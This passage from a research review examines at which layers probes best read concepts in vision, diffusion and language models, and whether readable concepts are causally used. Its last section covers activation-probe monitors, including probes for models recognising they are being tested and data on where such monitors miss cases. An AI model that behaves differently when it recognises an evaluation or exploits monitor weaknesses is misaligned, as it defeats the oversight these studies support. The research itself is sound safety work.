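When the decoder has only one block, the encoder's last layers have to do much of the rendering, and categories are harder to read there. A longer decoder takes over this rendering, so categories become easier to read at the encoder's end. It is unlikely that the longer decoder simply produced a better encoder, because accuracy after further training (last column) hardly changed.

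Better reconstruction does not seem to explain the gain either. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) reports that adding layers to a masked autoencoder reduced its reconstruction error, but that lower error did not always come with a more accurate linear probe. Together, these results make MAE, which looked like a counterexample, good evidence for the distance explanation. An even more direct test would be to probe the decoder layers too, where accuracy should fall if the explanation is right.

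BEiT is a harder case because it has no separate decoder. Its training hides about 40% of the image patches, and a softmax classifier on the last layer predicts a visual token for each hidden patch (*BEiT*, 2021). BERT learns from words in much the same way. Both are non-autoregressive transformers in which every position can attend to every other. Yet Skean and colleagues found that BERT, unlike BEiT, performs best before its last layer.

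None of the three explanations predicts this difference. Neither model should have a middle peak if autoregression causes such peaks, and the two should behave alike if architecture decides the depth. If distance from raw data decides it, both should peak before the end, since BEiT's last layer has to specify what a patch looks like.

There are two reasons to check the BEiT result before drawing a conclusion from it. The first is that BEiT learns its decoder inside the same transformer as its encoder, which *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) notes strongly affects the later layers. *Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) likewise describes masked-image methods before MAE as using one network both to represent the picture and to reconstruct the hidden patches. Both descriptions suggest that concepts would become harder to read near BEiT's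 output. The second reason is that the result depends on which weights were used, because BEiT's developers also trained versions further on labelled images, which makes the last layers better at recognising categories.

The difference may also arise because words are less raw than pixels. Kaiming He and colleagues point out that a missing word carries a lot of meaning, while pixels are at a lower level than the categories people usually want to recognise. The distance explanation treats both as raw data, and it would be more precise if it specified how far each kind of output is from the concept in question. But we would then expect a milder decline in BERT than in BEiT, and Skean and colleagues found the opposite.

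Walmer and colleagues also provide good evidence against the architecture explanation. They compared six vision transformers with the same basic 12-layer design, trained with labels, captions, contrastive methods or reconstruction. In the last layers, the models trained with labels, captions or contrastive methods used only global attention heads, which attend across the whole image. MAE and BEiT kept a mixture of local and global heads there, presumably because they had to reconstruct every region. The best layer varied with both the model and the task, so the architecture alone did not determine it.

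### Moving the peak by training

Yu, Kwak and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise ImageNet categories from the activations of SiT-XL, a diffusion transformer with 28 layers. Accuracy peaked at layer 20, a relative depth of 0.71, and then fell quickly. They suggest that the later layers have to move away from meaning to produce fine detail. Diffusion transformers are not autoregressive, so the peak must have another cause, which could be that the model's input and output are both raw data.

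They then changed the training to bring abstract content forward. Their method, REPA, uses DINOv2 as a guide:

1. Give DINOv2 the clean picture and record its output y_n for each patch n.
2. Give the diffusion model the noisy version and record the activation h_n for each patch at an early layer, usually layer 8.
3. Pass h_n through a small network p and measure how similar the result is to y_n.
4. Train the diffusion model to increase this similarity as well as to remove the noise.

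The full quantity to minimise is:

L = L_denoise − λ E[(1/N) Σ_n sim(y_n, p(h_n))]

N is the number of patches, and λ sets the weight of the similarity. With this training, the activations were much more similar to DINOv2's after only about eight layers, and linear probes were more accurate. The model also needed fewer than 400,000 steps to match the picture quality of an ordinary SiT-XL trained for 7 million. Yu, Kwak and colleagues explain that later layers can be devoted to fine detail once the early ones have captured the content.

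The greater similarity at layer 8 is unsurprising, since the training rewarded it directly. The better pictures are more informative, because they show that the network could use abstract content at that depth. But REPA takes this content from another network, so it doesn't show whether a diffusion model could move its own concepts to earlier layers.

Haghighi, van Delft and colleagues (2025), in *LayerSync*, showed that it can. They replaced DINOv2 with a deeper layer of the same diffusion model:

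L = L_denoise − λ E[(1/N) Σ_n sim(h_n at layer k, h_n at layer k′)], with k < k′

LayerSync trains an early layer, k, to resemble a deeper layer, k′, and blocks the training signal that would pull k′ towards k. In the main experiment, k was 8 and k′ was 16. To separate the effect on concepts from the effect on picture quality, Haghighi and colleagues compared two models that made pictures of similar quality, one trained with LayerSync for 160 passes through the data and one trained without it for 1,400. Averaged over the layers, LayerSync improved the accuracy of probes for categories by 32.4% and their segmentation score by 63.3%. It also changed which layer scored best and raised the best layer's score.

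It is less clear what determines the peak's new position. Haghighi and colleagues report that the peak often moves to the deeper of the two aligned layers. But when they aligned layer 6 with either layer 10 or layer 18 in a separate test, the deeper target moved the peak to an earlier layer, not a later one as expected if the peak followed the target. The separate test used models at an early stage of training, which may explain the difference.

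The choice of target layer also gives indirect evidence about the last layers. Haghighi and colleagues measured picture quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, so lower is better. Without LayerSync, the distance was 26.5. Aligning layer 11 with layer 19 or 21 reduced it to 17.6 and 17.1 respectively, but aligning it with layer 23 reduced the distance only to 20.0. They recommend not using the last 20% of layers as targets because those layers mainly decode. This fits the quick fall in probe accuracy that Yu, Kwak and colleagues found after layer 20.

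Both methods move abstract content to different depths without changing the layers of the diffusion model or the raw data at its two ends. Architecture and distance from raw data therefore cannot alone determine the exact depth of a peak. The distance explanation predicts that abstract content rises and then falls, but not exactly where. Wan 2.2, for example, aligns best with captions a quarter of the way through, while Veo3 has two peaks. The details of training influence how soon the rise comes.

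### A comparison that would decide

Distance from raw data explains the depth in more of these networks than training objective or architecture does. It fits classifiers, GANs, diffusion models, MAE and all three language models. BEiT is the clearest exception. Autoregression may also affect the depth, because concepts are most readable before the end of the transformer in AIM but not in MAE, although both have a separate part for producing pixels.

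To separate the explanations, researchers would need to vary the training objective and the output independently. They could train four transformers of the same size on the same pictures. Two would predict the next patch, and two would fill in hidden patches. Within each pair, one would produce pixels and the other abstract features, such as those that DINOv2 computes for the missing patch. The explanations predict different depths for the best layer:

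| Task | Output | Autoregression explanation | Distance explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next patch | Pixels | Middle | Middle |
| Next patch | Abstract features | Middle | Late |
| Hidden patches | Pixels | Late | Middle |
| Hidden patches | Abstract features | Late | Late |

If architecture decides the depth, it should be the same in all four rows. The second and third rows are decisive, but iGPT, VIM and AIM all belong to the first. Every network would need the same kind of attention, because models that predict the next patch normally cannot attend to later patches, while models that fill in hidden patches can. The networks should also have no separate decoder or head, or the researchers should probe those layers too.

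Parts of this experiment have already been done. El-Nouby and colleagues trained AIM's architecture on both tasks with pixels as the output. An attention probe reached 78.2% after next-patch training, compared with 77.8% when the network filled in 75% of the patches and 70.3% when it filled in half. Each model has only one score, which doesn't show the depth at which its accuracy peaks. Chen and colleagues also trained iGPT-L to fill in hidden pixels, and found that probes were less accurate at every layer than in the autoregressive version. They compared the two versions' best scores but not the depths at which those scores occurred. A full probe curve for either pair would test the first and third rows of the table.

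## Whether the layer where a concept can be read is the layer where it is used

Training objective, architecture and distance from raw data may explain where a probe reads a concept best. Researchers often go a step further and infer that the network also uses the concept at that layer. The full argument has five steps:

1. A probe predicts the concept from a layer's activations, well above a suitable baseline.
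2. The activations therefore contain the concept in a form that a weighted sum can recover.
3. The direction that the probe found is the one along which the network represents the concept.
4. Later parts of the network read that direction.
5. They read it mainly from this layer, because the probe is most accurate here.

A good probe score supports the claim that the concept is recoverable, but not the three claims after it. Suppose a layer has two units, h1 and h2, which both equal 1 when a picture contains a dog and 0 otherwise, and the network computes its output from h1 alone. Probes that read h1, h2 or their average are perfectly accurate. Setting h1 to zero changes the output but setting h2 to zero does not, and probe accuracy can't reveal this difference.

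The layer where a probe reads a concept best may not be the layer where the model uses it. A transformer might use a rough version of a concept at layer 5, then compute a cleaner version at layer 10 that no later layer uses. Probe accuracy would peak at layer 10, even though the model used the concept at layer 5. The residual stream can also carry a concept through many layers that don't use it.

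*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) expresses the missing evidence as a formula. An intervention on h_c, the part of the activations along the candidate direction, has to change the output y:

p(y | do(h_c := h̃)) ≠ p(y)

Here h̃ is the replacement value, and "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of observing it. Re-scoring the edited StyleGAN pictures was a test of this general kind.

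### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed an early test of this kind for language models. They removed whatever linear probes could read about a property and checked whether the model became worse at its task. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new classifier did better than guessing the most common label. For a direction w of length 1, the deletion is:

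h′ = h − (w · h) w

Removing any directions can damage the model's performance, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In another control, they gave the model back the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output step, to test whether losing that property had caused the damage.

The table shows the results, in percentages, for BERT's last layer when the model could see the word it had to predict. Before any removal, the model predicted 94% of words correctly.

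| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

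Probes identified phrase boundaries with about 59% accuracy, far above chance, yet removing the boundary information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with importance (0.09), although six is too few to measure a correlation well.

The large drops at the top of the table are less reliable. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, which left little other information either. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for the first three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). With the original method, random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal for two of the three. They then tried Mean Projection, which deletes only one direction per label, the one from the average of all other labels to the average of that label.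 Removing grammatical relations this way took 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. BERT does use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points instead of 87.

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from one layer at a time. When the word was hidden, coarse parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read them accurately only towards the end. When the word was visible, probes read them with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removal did most harm at layer 11, with a drop of 41 points. Tenney and colleagues' probes had placed parts of speech early in BERT. These results come from the original removal method, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but removing parts of speech did do more harm than removing random directions.

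Phrase boundaries also had some influence in the middle of the network when the word was hidden. Removing them from the last layer had no effect, perhaps because BERT had already used them in earlier layers.

### Readable but not used

Even within one layer, a probe may rely on features that the model does not use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for whether a statement is true, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked these features in two ways, by their alignment with the probe's weights and by how strongly small changes in each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

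Removing features that ranked highly both for the probe and for their effect on the answer flipped 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing an equally large set that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%. The first set was expected to have a larger effect, because the researchers had picked its features partly for their effect on the answer. The weak effect of the probe-only features is more informative, but some of them are seldom active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their activity as well as their weight in the probe, removing them flipped 17.6% of the answers.

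Whether a probe finds a direction the network uses also depends on how the probe is fitted. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) fits probes with ordinary regression and with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It compares both with directions chosen for how intervening on them affects the output. The ridge probes' directions were close to these, but unpenalised probes could decode a variable well along directions the network does not use.

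Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared what a probe can read with what a model can report. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to its activations for one of them:

h_t ← h_t + α r v, for every token t of the chosen sentence

Here v is a direction of length 1, r is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and α is the strength. The prompt then included a question about which sentence had been altered. A linear probe at layer 24 was used to predict the answer from the activations at the end of the prompt. Guessing is right 11.1% of the time.

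| Stage of training | Layer of the change | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

All three rows use a strength of 4. Early in training, the location was almost perfectly readable, but the model answered at chance. Before the model had any training, a probe reached 37.2% accuracy, compared with 11.3% with shuffled labels. The architecture can therefore carry a trace of the change to the end of the prompt before the model has learned to use it.

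The comparison is slightly uneven, because the probe learned from 288 labelled examples while the model had none. A model so early in training may also fail simply because it can't follow the question. The model's later success does not prove that it uses the same direction as the probe, because Rubin and colleagues did not remove that direction and test the model again.

### Used before the peak

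Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both concepts that could be read where the network didn't use them and concepts it used where they could barely be read. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. In the middle layers, they replaced the activation of the shape in a one-shape picture with the activation of the same shape in a two-shape picture. The network's answer changed from one to two, even though probes could barely read the count from such activations.

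In the final layers, probes read the count from the shapes' activations with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations no longer changed the network's answer, which comes from a separate summary token. Probes could read the count from that token by the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still moving information from the shapes to the summary token in the middle layers, so later layers would have overwritten a swapped summary. Because the test measures the network's own answer, it is strong evidence that a network can use a concept before the layer where probes read it most accurately, although the task is artificial.

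The largest study of this question in generative models concerns physics. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, tested three video diffusion transformers, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. They asked whether a probe could tell physically possible clips from impossible ones, such as a clip in which an object vanishes behind a screen. Instead of adding random noise to a real clip, they ran the generation process backwards, from the clip towards noise:

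z_(t+Δt) = z_t + Δt f(z_t, t)

Here z_t is the compressed video at noise level t, and f is the network's estimate of the direction towards noise. This procedure approximately recovers the series of states the model would have passed through to generate the clip. The researchers took 100 steps, averaged each block's activations over all positions, and trained a separate linear probe for every block and noise level.

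At 50% noise, WAN-1.3B reached 81.27% accuracy, averaged over its blocks and two sets of clips. The best comparison encoder, V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, which learns by predicting abstract representations of missing parts of videos, reached 71.36%. Averaging over blocks favours networks that keep the concept readable at many depths, so these figures don't compare the networks' best layers. On IntPhys 2, a harder set with realistic scenes and moving cameras, all the models fell to about 55–68%, and the diffusion models did no better than the encoders overall.

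Probes on the compressed videos scored 50%, which is chance. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the physical signal is absent from the input and arises inside the transformer. But layers cannot add information, so the transformer can only have made a signal already in the input linearly readable. The result also depends on following the generation process closely. With 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still reproduced the clip fairly well, but WAN's probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%.

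Probes for plausibility did best well past the middle of each network, at relative depths of roughly 0.6 to 0.75. This held at most noise levels. To see which blocks influence the result, the researchers generated videos again while adding noise to one block's activations at every step:

h̃ = h + α σ(h) ε

Here σ(h) is the spread of the activations at each position, ε is random noise, and α is 0.5. The researchers ran each new video backwards, applied the plausibility probes, and recorded how much higher its implausibility score was than that of the undisturbed version.

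| Model | Blocks | Best block for the probe | Blocks most sensitive to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAN-1.3B | 30 | 22 | 0–8, especially 3–5 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 30 | 21 | the first few |
| LTX-2B | 28 | 17 | both ends |

In all three models, the most readable blocks were different from the most sensitive blocks. Esmati and colleagues infer that the models establish physical structure early and that it becomes easiest to read later.

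The intervention is weaker evidence of where physics is used than the probes are of where it can be read. Its effect is measured with probes, which may respond to any unusual video. The noise also disturbs everything in a block, not just physics, and an early disturbance passes through more of the network. Blocks 3–5 of WAN could therefore matter for making a coherent video of any kind. A more specific test would delete only the direction that separates possible from impossible clips and have people judge the new videos.

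Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, intervened on individual features in a 12-layer CLIP vision transformer. They fed it 1.3 million images of pure noise and trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's activations. To find out what the features represented, they looked at which real photographs activated each one most. They called a feature interpretable if the labels of its top 16 photographs were very similar in meaning. To test whether it could change the output, they added its direction d to the activations for unrelated photographs:

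h′ = h + α d

A feature counted as steerable only if steering it changed the predicted label of all 32 photographs to the feature's own label. Many layers had interpretable features, but the steerable ones were mostly in the early and middle layers. The example features from the last layer had some of the clearest meanings, such as elephants and cat faces.

This may be because a change near the output has few layers left in which to spread. Suresh and colleagues also searched for a suitable α, so the test shows only that a feature can control the output when made strong enough, not that the network relies on it for ordinary photographs.

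### Readable at every layer

When a concept can be read at every layer of a network, probe accuracy is almost no help in finding where the network uses it. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) studied programming concepts in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 28-layer language model for code. For each Python concept, such as a "while" loop, one set of prompts contained the real construct and another contained the same keyword in a comment, string or variable name. Linear probes distinguished the two sets with 97.6–99.7% accuracy at every layer, for 24 concepts.

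Wilam then looked for units strongly active for the construct but not for the bare keyword, and set them to zero at one layer. The table shows how much more this lowered the log probability of the correct next token after the real construct than after the bare keyword. Negative numbers mean that the drop was larger after the construct. The last column gives the same measure for the same number of random units.

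| Concept | Layer | Units removed | Effect | Effect of random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| import | 21 | 72 | −0.054 | −0.007 |
| try | 20 | 473 | −0.053 | +0.066 |
| while | 19 | 299 | −0.051 | +0.042 |
| assert | 18 | 176 | −0.032 | +0.004 |
| function definition | 20 | 86 | −0.018 | −0.009 |
| for | 21 | 44 | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| break | 19 | 362 | −0.032 | −0.066 |

The effect was clear for four concepts and marginal for function definitions and "for". For "break", removing random units had a larger effect than removing the selected ones. Removing sets of fewer than about 20 units had no measurable effect, though probes still read those concepts with over 97% accuracy. The largest effect, −0.054, is a relative difference of only about 5% in the probability of the next token.

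The model may still use those concepts despite the failures, because a probe can combine many weakly active units, whereas Wilam removed only strongly active ones. The probe curve may also be flat because the task is easy, as a probe could succeed by detecting that the text is inside a comment or string. The largest effects were in layers 18–21, within the region where Wilam found the largest share of concept-specific units, so counting those units was a better guide to depth than the probes were. This evidence comes from one model and one language.

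*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast in Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model. A probe using all 4,096 dimensions could distinguish the tasks at any depth, but an intervention had its largest effect at layer 5. A narrower probe, restricted to the direction used in the intervention, was also perfectly accurate at layer 5 but worked well from layer 0 to layer 15.

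### When an intervention does nothing

Changing a layer can fail to affect the output even though the network uses the concept, for example because later layers may repair the change. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes the same problem with steering. The effect of pushing one layer's activations along a probe's direction disappeared within a few layers, but it lasted to the output when the researchers pushed a range of layers.

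The intervention may also be too weak or point in the wrong direction. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) guards against this with a check fixed in advance. It first applied its steering method at the position where the model gives its answer, where steering ought to work. The steering changed none of 400 answers, so the paper draws no conclusion about whether the model uses what the probe reads.

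These problems also affect the finding in *Encoded Early, Used Late* that a partner's expertise was readable long before it affected the output. The researchers took the difference in activations between conversations with partners of different expertise and added it at one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. They measured the effect with a probe at the last layer:

effect = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

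Each p is the probe's confidence in the level of expertise from the source conversation. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, the probe's best layer, and 0.86 at layer 36. But later layers could draw on the partner's messages again and undo a change made at layer 8. Expertise had also become nearly unreadable by layer 40, so the last-layer probe measures the effect poorly. Late changes replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, although the overall shift in next-token probabilities was tiny. The study suggests that expertise can be read early and is used late, but it doesn't show that layer 8 is irrelevant.

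### How far a peak can be trusted

Comparisons of the best layer for reading a concept with the best layer for steering it give mixed results. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotions in three models that take in text, sound and images. Steering worked best at relative depths of 0.48 to 0.74, while probes worked best at depths of 0.29 to 1.00. The best probe layer came after the best steering layer in two models and before it in the third.

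In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, adding a direction for joy at the layer where the probe worked best raised the joy in the model's text by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same increase as from adding a random direction. Wang and colleagues describe steering at other layers as 26 times as effective, based on changing four layers at once. Changing only layer 18 raised joy by 0.15, with a margin of error that just included zero.

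The layer where a concept is easiest to read is sometimes close to the layer where steering works best. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared the two in speech models. For the speaker's age in HuBERT, the probe was best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12, and the rankings of layers by probe and by steering had a correlation of 0.64. For the speaker's gender in Whisper, the probe was best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23, and the rankings were unrelated. The best layer for a probe can therefore be a reasonable place to start looking for an effect, but the effect will not always be there.

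A peak in probe scores suggests that, on similar data, the same kind of probe should do best at about that depth. It does not justify dismissing layers with lower scores, since the counting network used activations from which probes could barely read the count. To claim that a network uses a concept at a certain depth, researchers need to intervene at several depths and measure the network's own output. They also need to compare the result with that of a random change of the same size, and confirm that the method works in a case where an effect is certain.

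## Where to place a monitor

A monitor is a probe that reads activations while a model runs and flags inputs whose score for a concept passes a threshold. Showing that a network uses a concept requires an intervention, but a monitor only needs a layer where the concept is readable on new data. In the network that had two units for "dog", a monitor on h2 would find dogs just as well as one on h1, even though the network computed its output from h1 alone. Builders have to choose the layer using their labelled examples, which may be easier to classify than real traffic or may favour one layer by chance.

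### High-stakes requests

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a monitor for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They monitored Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, and trained their probes on examples written by GPT-4o. To choose a layer, they used five-fold cross-validation, training a probe on four fifths of the examples and testing it on the rest, with each fifth serving once as the test set. The accuracy of a probe that averaged over all tokens rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly. They used layer 31, which had scored best in an earlier round of cross-validation.

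The final monitor was an attention probe at that layer. Its average AUROC was above 0.91 on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes and ordinary chats. But with the threshold set to give 1% false alarms, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best monitor that used a language model to read the text caught 55%.

If one request in 1,000 is high-stakes, then among 100,000 requests the probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 4% of its flags would be correct, so McKenzie and colleagues recommend it as a first filter. The probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while prompting Llama-3.3-70B to judge the same text needs about 140 billion. The probe's count excludes computing the activations, because the model has already computed them to answer the user.

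In the combined system, the probe scored every conversation, and a language model also judged those with scores closest to the median. This usually gave better results than the language model alone for the same amount of compute. But half the examples in each test set were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the classes. In traffic where high-stakes requests are rare, the median would fall among low-stakes ones, and the system would need another rule for finding doubtful cases.

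The choice of layer has a weakness too. McKenzie and colleagues chose the layer using a probe that averages over tokens, but they deployed an attention probe. In the video model Veo3, these two kinds of probe worked best at different depths. The slow decline after layer 30 suggests that the mismatch did little harm.

### Recognising a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises them. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for this recognition in the same Llama model. For each of six sets of examples, they trained a probe at each of the 80 layers and kept the one with the highest AUROC. The four best probes were at layers 23 and 24 and scored 0.794 to 0.829. A probe at layer 71 scored 0.642.

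Nguyen and colleagues continued with a layer-23 probe, which scored 0.816. Random directions at that layer scored 0.517, and classifiers based on prompt length or special characters scored below 0.6, so the probe detected more than those surface cues. But they chose the layers using the same dataset on which they computed the scores, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied the same concept in six newer models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation. At each layer ℓ, the probe's direction was the average difference between the activations at the last token:

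v_ℓ = (1/16) Σ_i (a_ℓ(real-use prompt i) − a_ℓ(evaluation prompt i))

They then tested how well this direction separated real chat requests from questions in an honesty benchmark. The best layer had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. The paper places the peaks of five models from the middle to the end of the network in one passage and in the early to middle layers in another, so the study is poor evidence for an exact depth.

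The sixth model, Nemotron3-49B, scored about 0.8 in its earliest layers and near chance in later ones. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the score over all tokens instead, the middle and late layers did separate the two kinds of prompt, but with an AUROC of about 0.3. Guessing gives 0.5, so the probe usually ranked the prompts the wrong way round. Reversing the sign would give 0.7, but the correct sign depended on the benchmark. A threshold fitted on mathematics and trivia questions gave below-chance accuracy on the honesty questions. Because a monitor has to apply one rule to every prompt, it could not rely on the averaged score.

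Token position may also explain part of the difference between the two studies. Nguyen and colleagues averaged over tokens, while Heidari and colleagues mostly read the last token.

### Self-harm and the last layers

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) tested linear probes trained to recognise social media posts about self-harm in four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. On both datasets and in all four models, the best layer was the last or the one before it. The rule of placing a monitor in the middle layers therefore fails here, although it would be reasonable for many of the language models discussed so far. The best AUROC was 0.70–0.82 on the dataset with more figurative language and 0.92–0.97 on the other.

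The depth also depended on the measure of separation. In Llama 3.2-3B, on the easier dataset, activations were projected onto the line between the two groups' averages. The gap between the groups, relative to their spread, was largest at layer 14 of 28, but the accuracy of trained probes kept rising until layer 27. A monitor that uses the difference of averages might therefore belong in the middle of this model, and one that uses a trained probe near the end.

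This is a counterexample to a general rule, but it comes from small models, and Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros did not standardise the activations. Their probes penalise large weights, and this penalty has less effect in layers with larger activations, so part of the trend could come from differences in activation size. The best depth also differs between concepts within one set of models. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), probes for harmful behaviour peaked around layers 32 to 48 and declined slightly at the end, whereas probes for the models' self-assessments scored above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards.

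### How harder examples move the best layer

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on two datasets to recognise harmful requests. In the easy set, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and a classifier given only the prompt's length reached an AUROC of 0.688. In the hard set, the harmless prompts were worded like harmful ones, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.534, close to chance.

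Between the two prompt sets, the best layer moved from 13 to 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 3 to 20 of 32 in Aya-Expanse-8B. Balani and Panda suggest that recognising meaning takes more computation than recognising a surface cue. Both the harmful and the harmless prompts changed between the sets, so the change in harmless prompts may not account for the whole shift.

The Qwen probe still scored 0.997 on the hard set in English, so testing only in English would have missed the drops in other languages. On translated prompts, the same kind of probe fell from 0.991 on the easy set to 0.786 on the hard set in Swahili, and from 0.977 to 0.561 in Amharic. Each layer was chosen by its English score, so another layer might have worked better in those languages.

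A study of motives offers a way to reject unsuitable layers before comparing scores. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked how the 48-layer model Gemma 4 12B interprets a doctor who learns of a colleague's billing fraud. They trained probes for duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm on short texts about 70 everyday events. Each event appeared once with each motive. They put a probe's score s on a common scale:

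I = (s − μ_0) / (μ_1 − μ_0)

Here μ_1 is the average score for texts that state the motive, and μ_0 is the average for texts that state its opposite. A layer had to pass up to three checks:

1. The probe had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.8 on events it had not seen.
2. Adding an irrelevant sentence, that the doctor acted "on a Tuesday afternoon", had to change I by less than 0.2.
3. For intent to harm only, a sentence denying that motive had to give an I below 0.5.

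Wu and Shi tested every third layer. Layers 27 to 45 passed for self-interest and intent to harm, and layers 33 to 45 passed for concern for others. For duty, layers 15, 18 and 27 to 45 passed. They selected these layers in a pilot, and all of them passed again in a second run with new simulated respondents.

Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that a probe will detect a motive that the text only implies. Adding a grudge to the story raised the probe's reading for intent to harm by 0.24. Adding a rivalry for a job raised the model's rating of self-interest by half the distance between its two reference points, but it raised the probe's reading by only 0.03. A monitor for self-interest built this way would have missed the motive, even though the model's rating reflected it.

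| Study | Concept | Model | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Being tested | Llama-3.3-70B | 23–24 of 80 | 0.29–0.30 |
| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes request | Llama-3.3-70B | 31 of 80 | 0.39 |
| Wu and Shi | Intent to harm | Gemma 4 12B | 27–45 of 48 | 0.56–0.94 |
| Balani and Panda | Harmful request, hard examples | Qwen2.5-7B | 23 of 28 | 0.82 |
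| Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros | Self-harm | Gemma-3-4B | 34 of 34 | 1.00 |

The table shows that a layer chosen for one monitor is a poor guess for another. The concepts themselves may not explain the differences in the depth at which they can be read, because the studies differ in many other ways.

### The luckiest of 80 layers

Suppose that a researcher trains one probe at each of 80 layers, that every probe has a true accuracy of 90%, and that each is tested on 200 prompts. The standard error of each measured accuracy is:

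√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

If the errors were independent, the best of 80 measurements would on average lie about 2.4 standard errors above the true value. The researcher would then report about 95% accuracy for a layer that is no better than the others.

In practice, probes at different layers make many of the same mistakes. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two layers, the expected result is:

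best measured accuracy ≈ 90% + √(1 − r) × 2.4 × 2.1%

With a correlation of 0.5, the best layer would show about 93.6% accuracy, and with 0.9 about 91.6%. If the layers really are equally good, choosing a lucky one doesn't make the monitor worse, but it leads users to expect too much. If they expect 95% accuracy and get 90%, the monitor makes twice as many mistakes as they planned for.

The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its accuracy on another. The chosen probe in the case above would then average 90%, because luck on the first set doesn't affect the second. When there are too few examples for a separate set, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop makes all the choices on part of the data and an outer loop tests the result on the rest.

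Estimates of the bias vary. It was at most 0.019 in *Character Information in Language Models*. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found a larger bias in networks trained on recordings of brain activity, where choosing the layer on separate data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by at most 0.191 across 36 cases. In nine cases, an intermediate layer that had seemed better than the output turned out to be more than 0.01 worse. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used nested cross-validation on two language models and reports negligible bias, but its inner loop compared numbers of dimensions, not layers.

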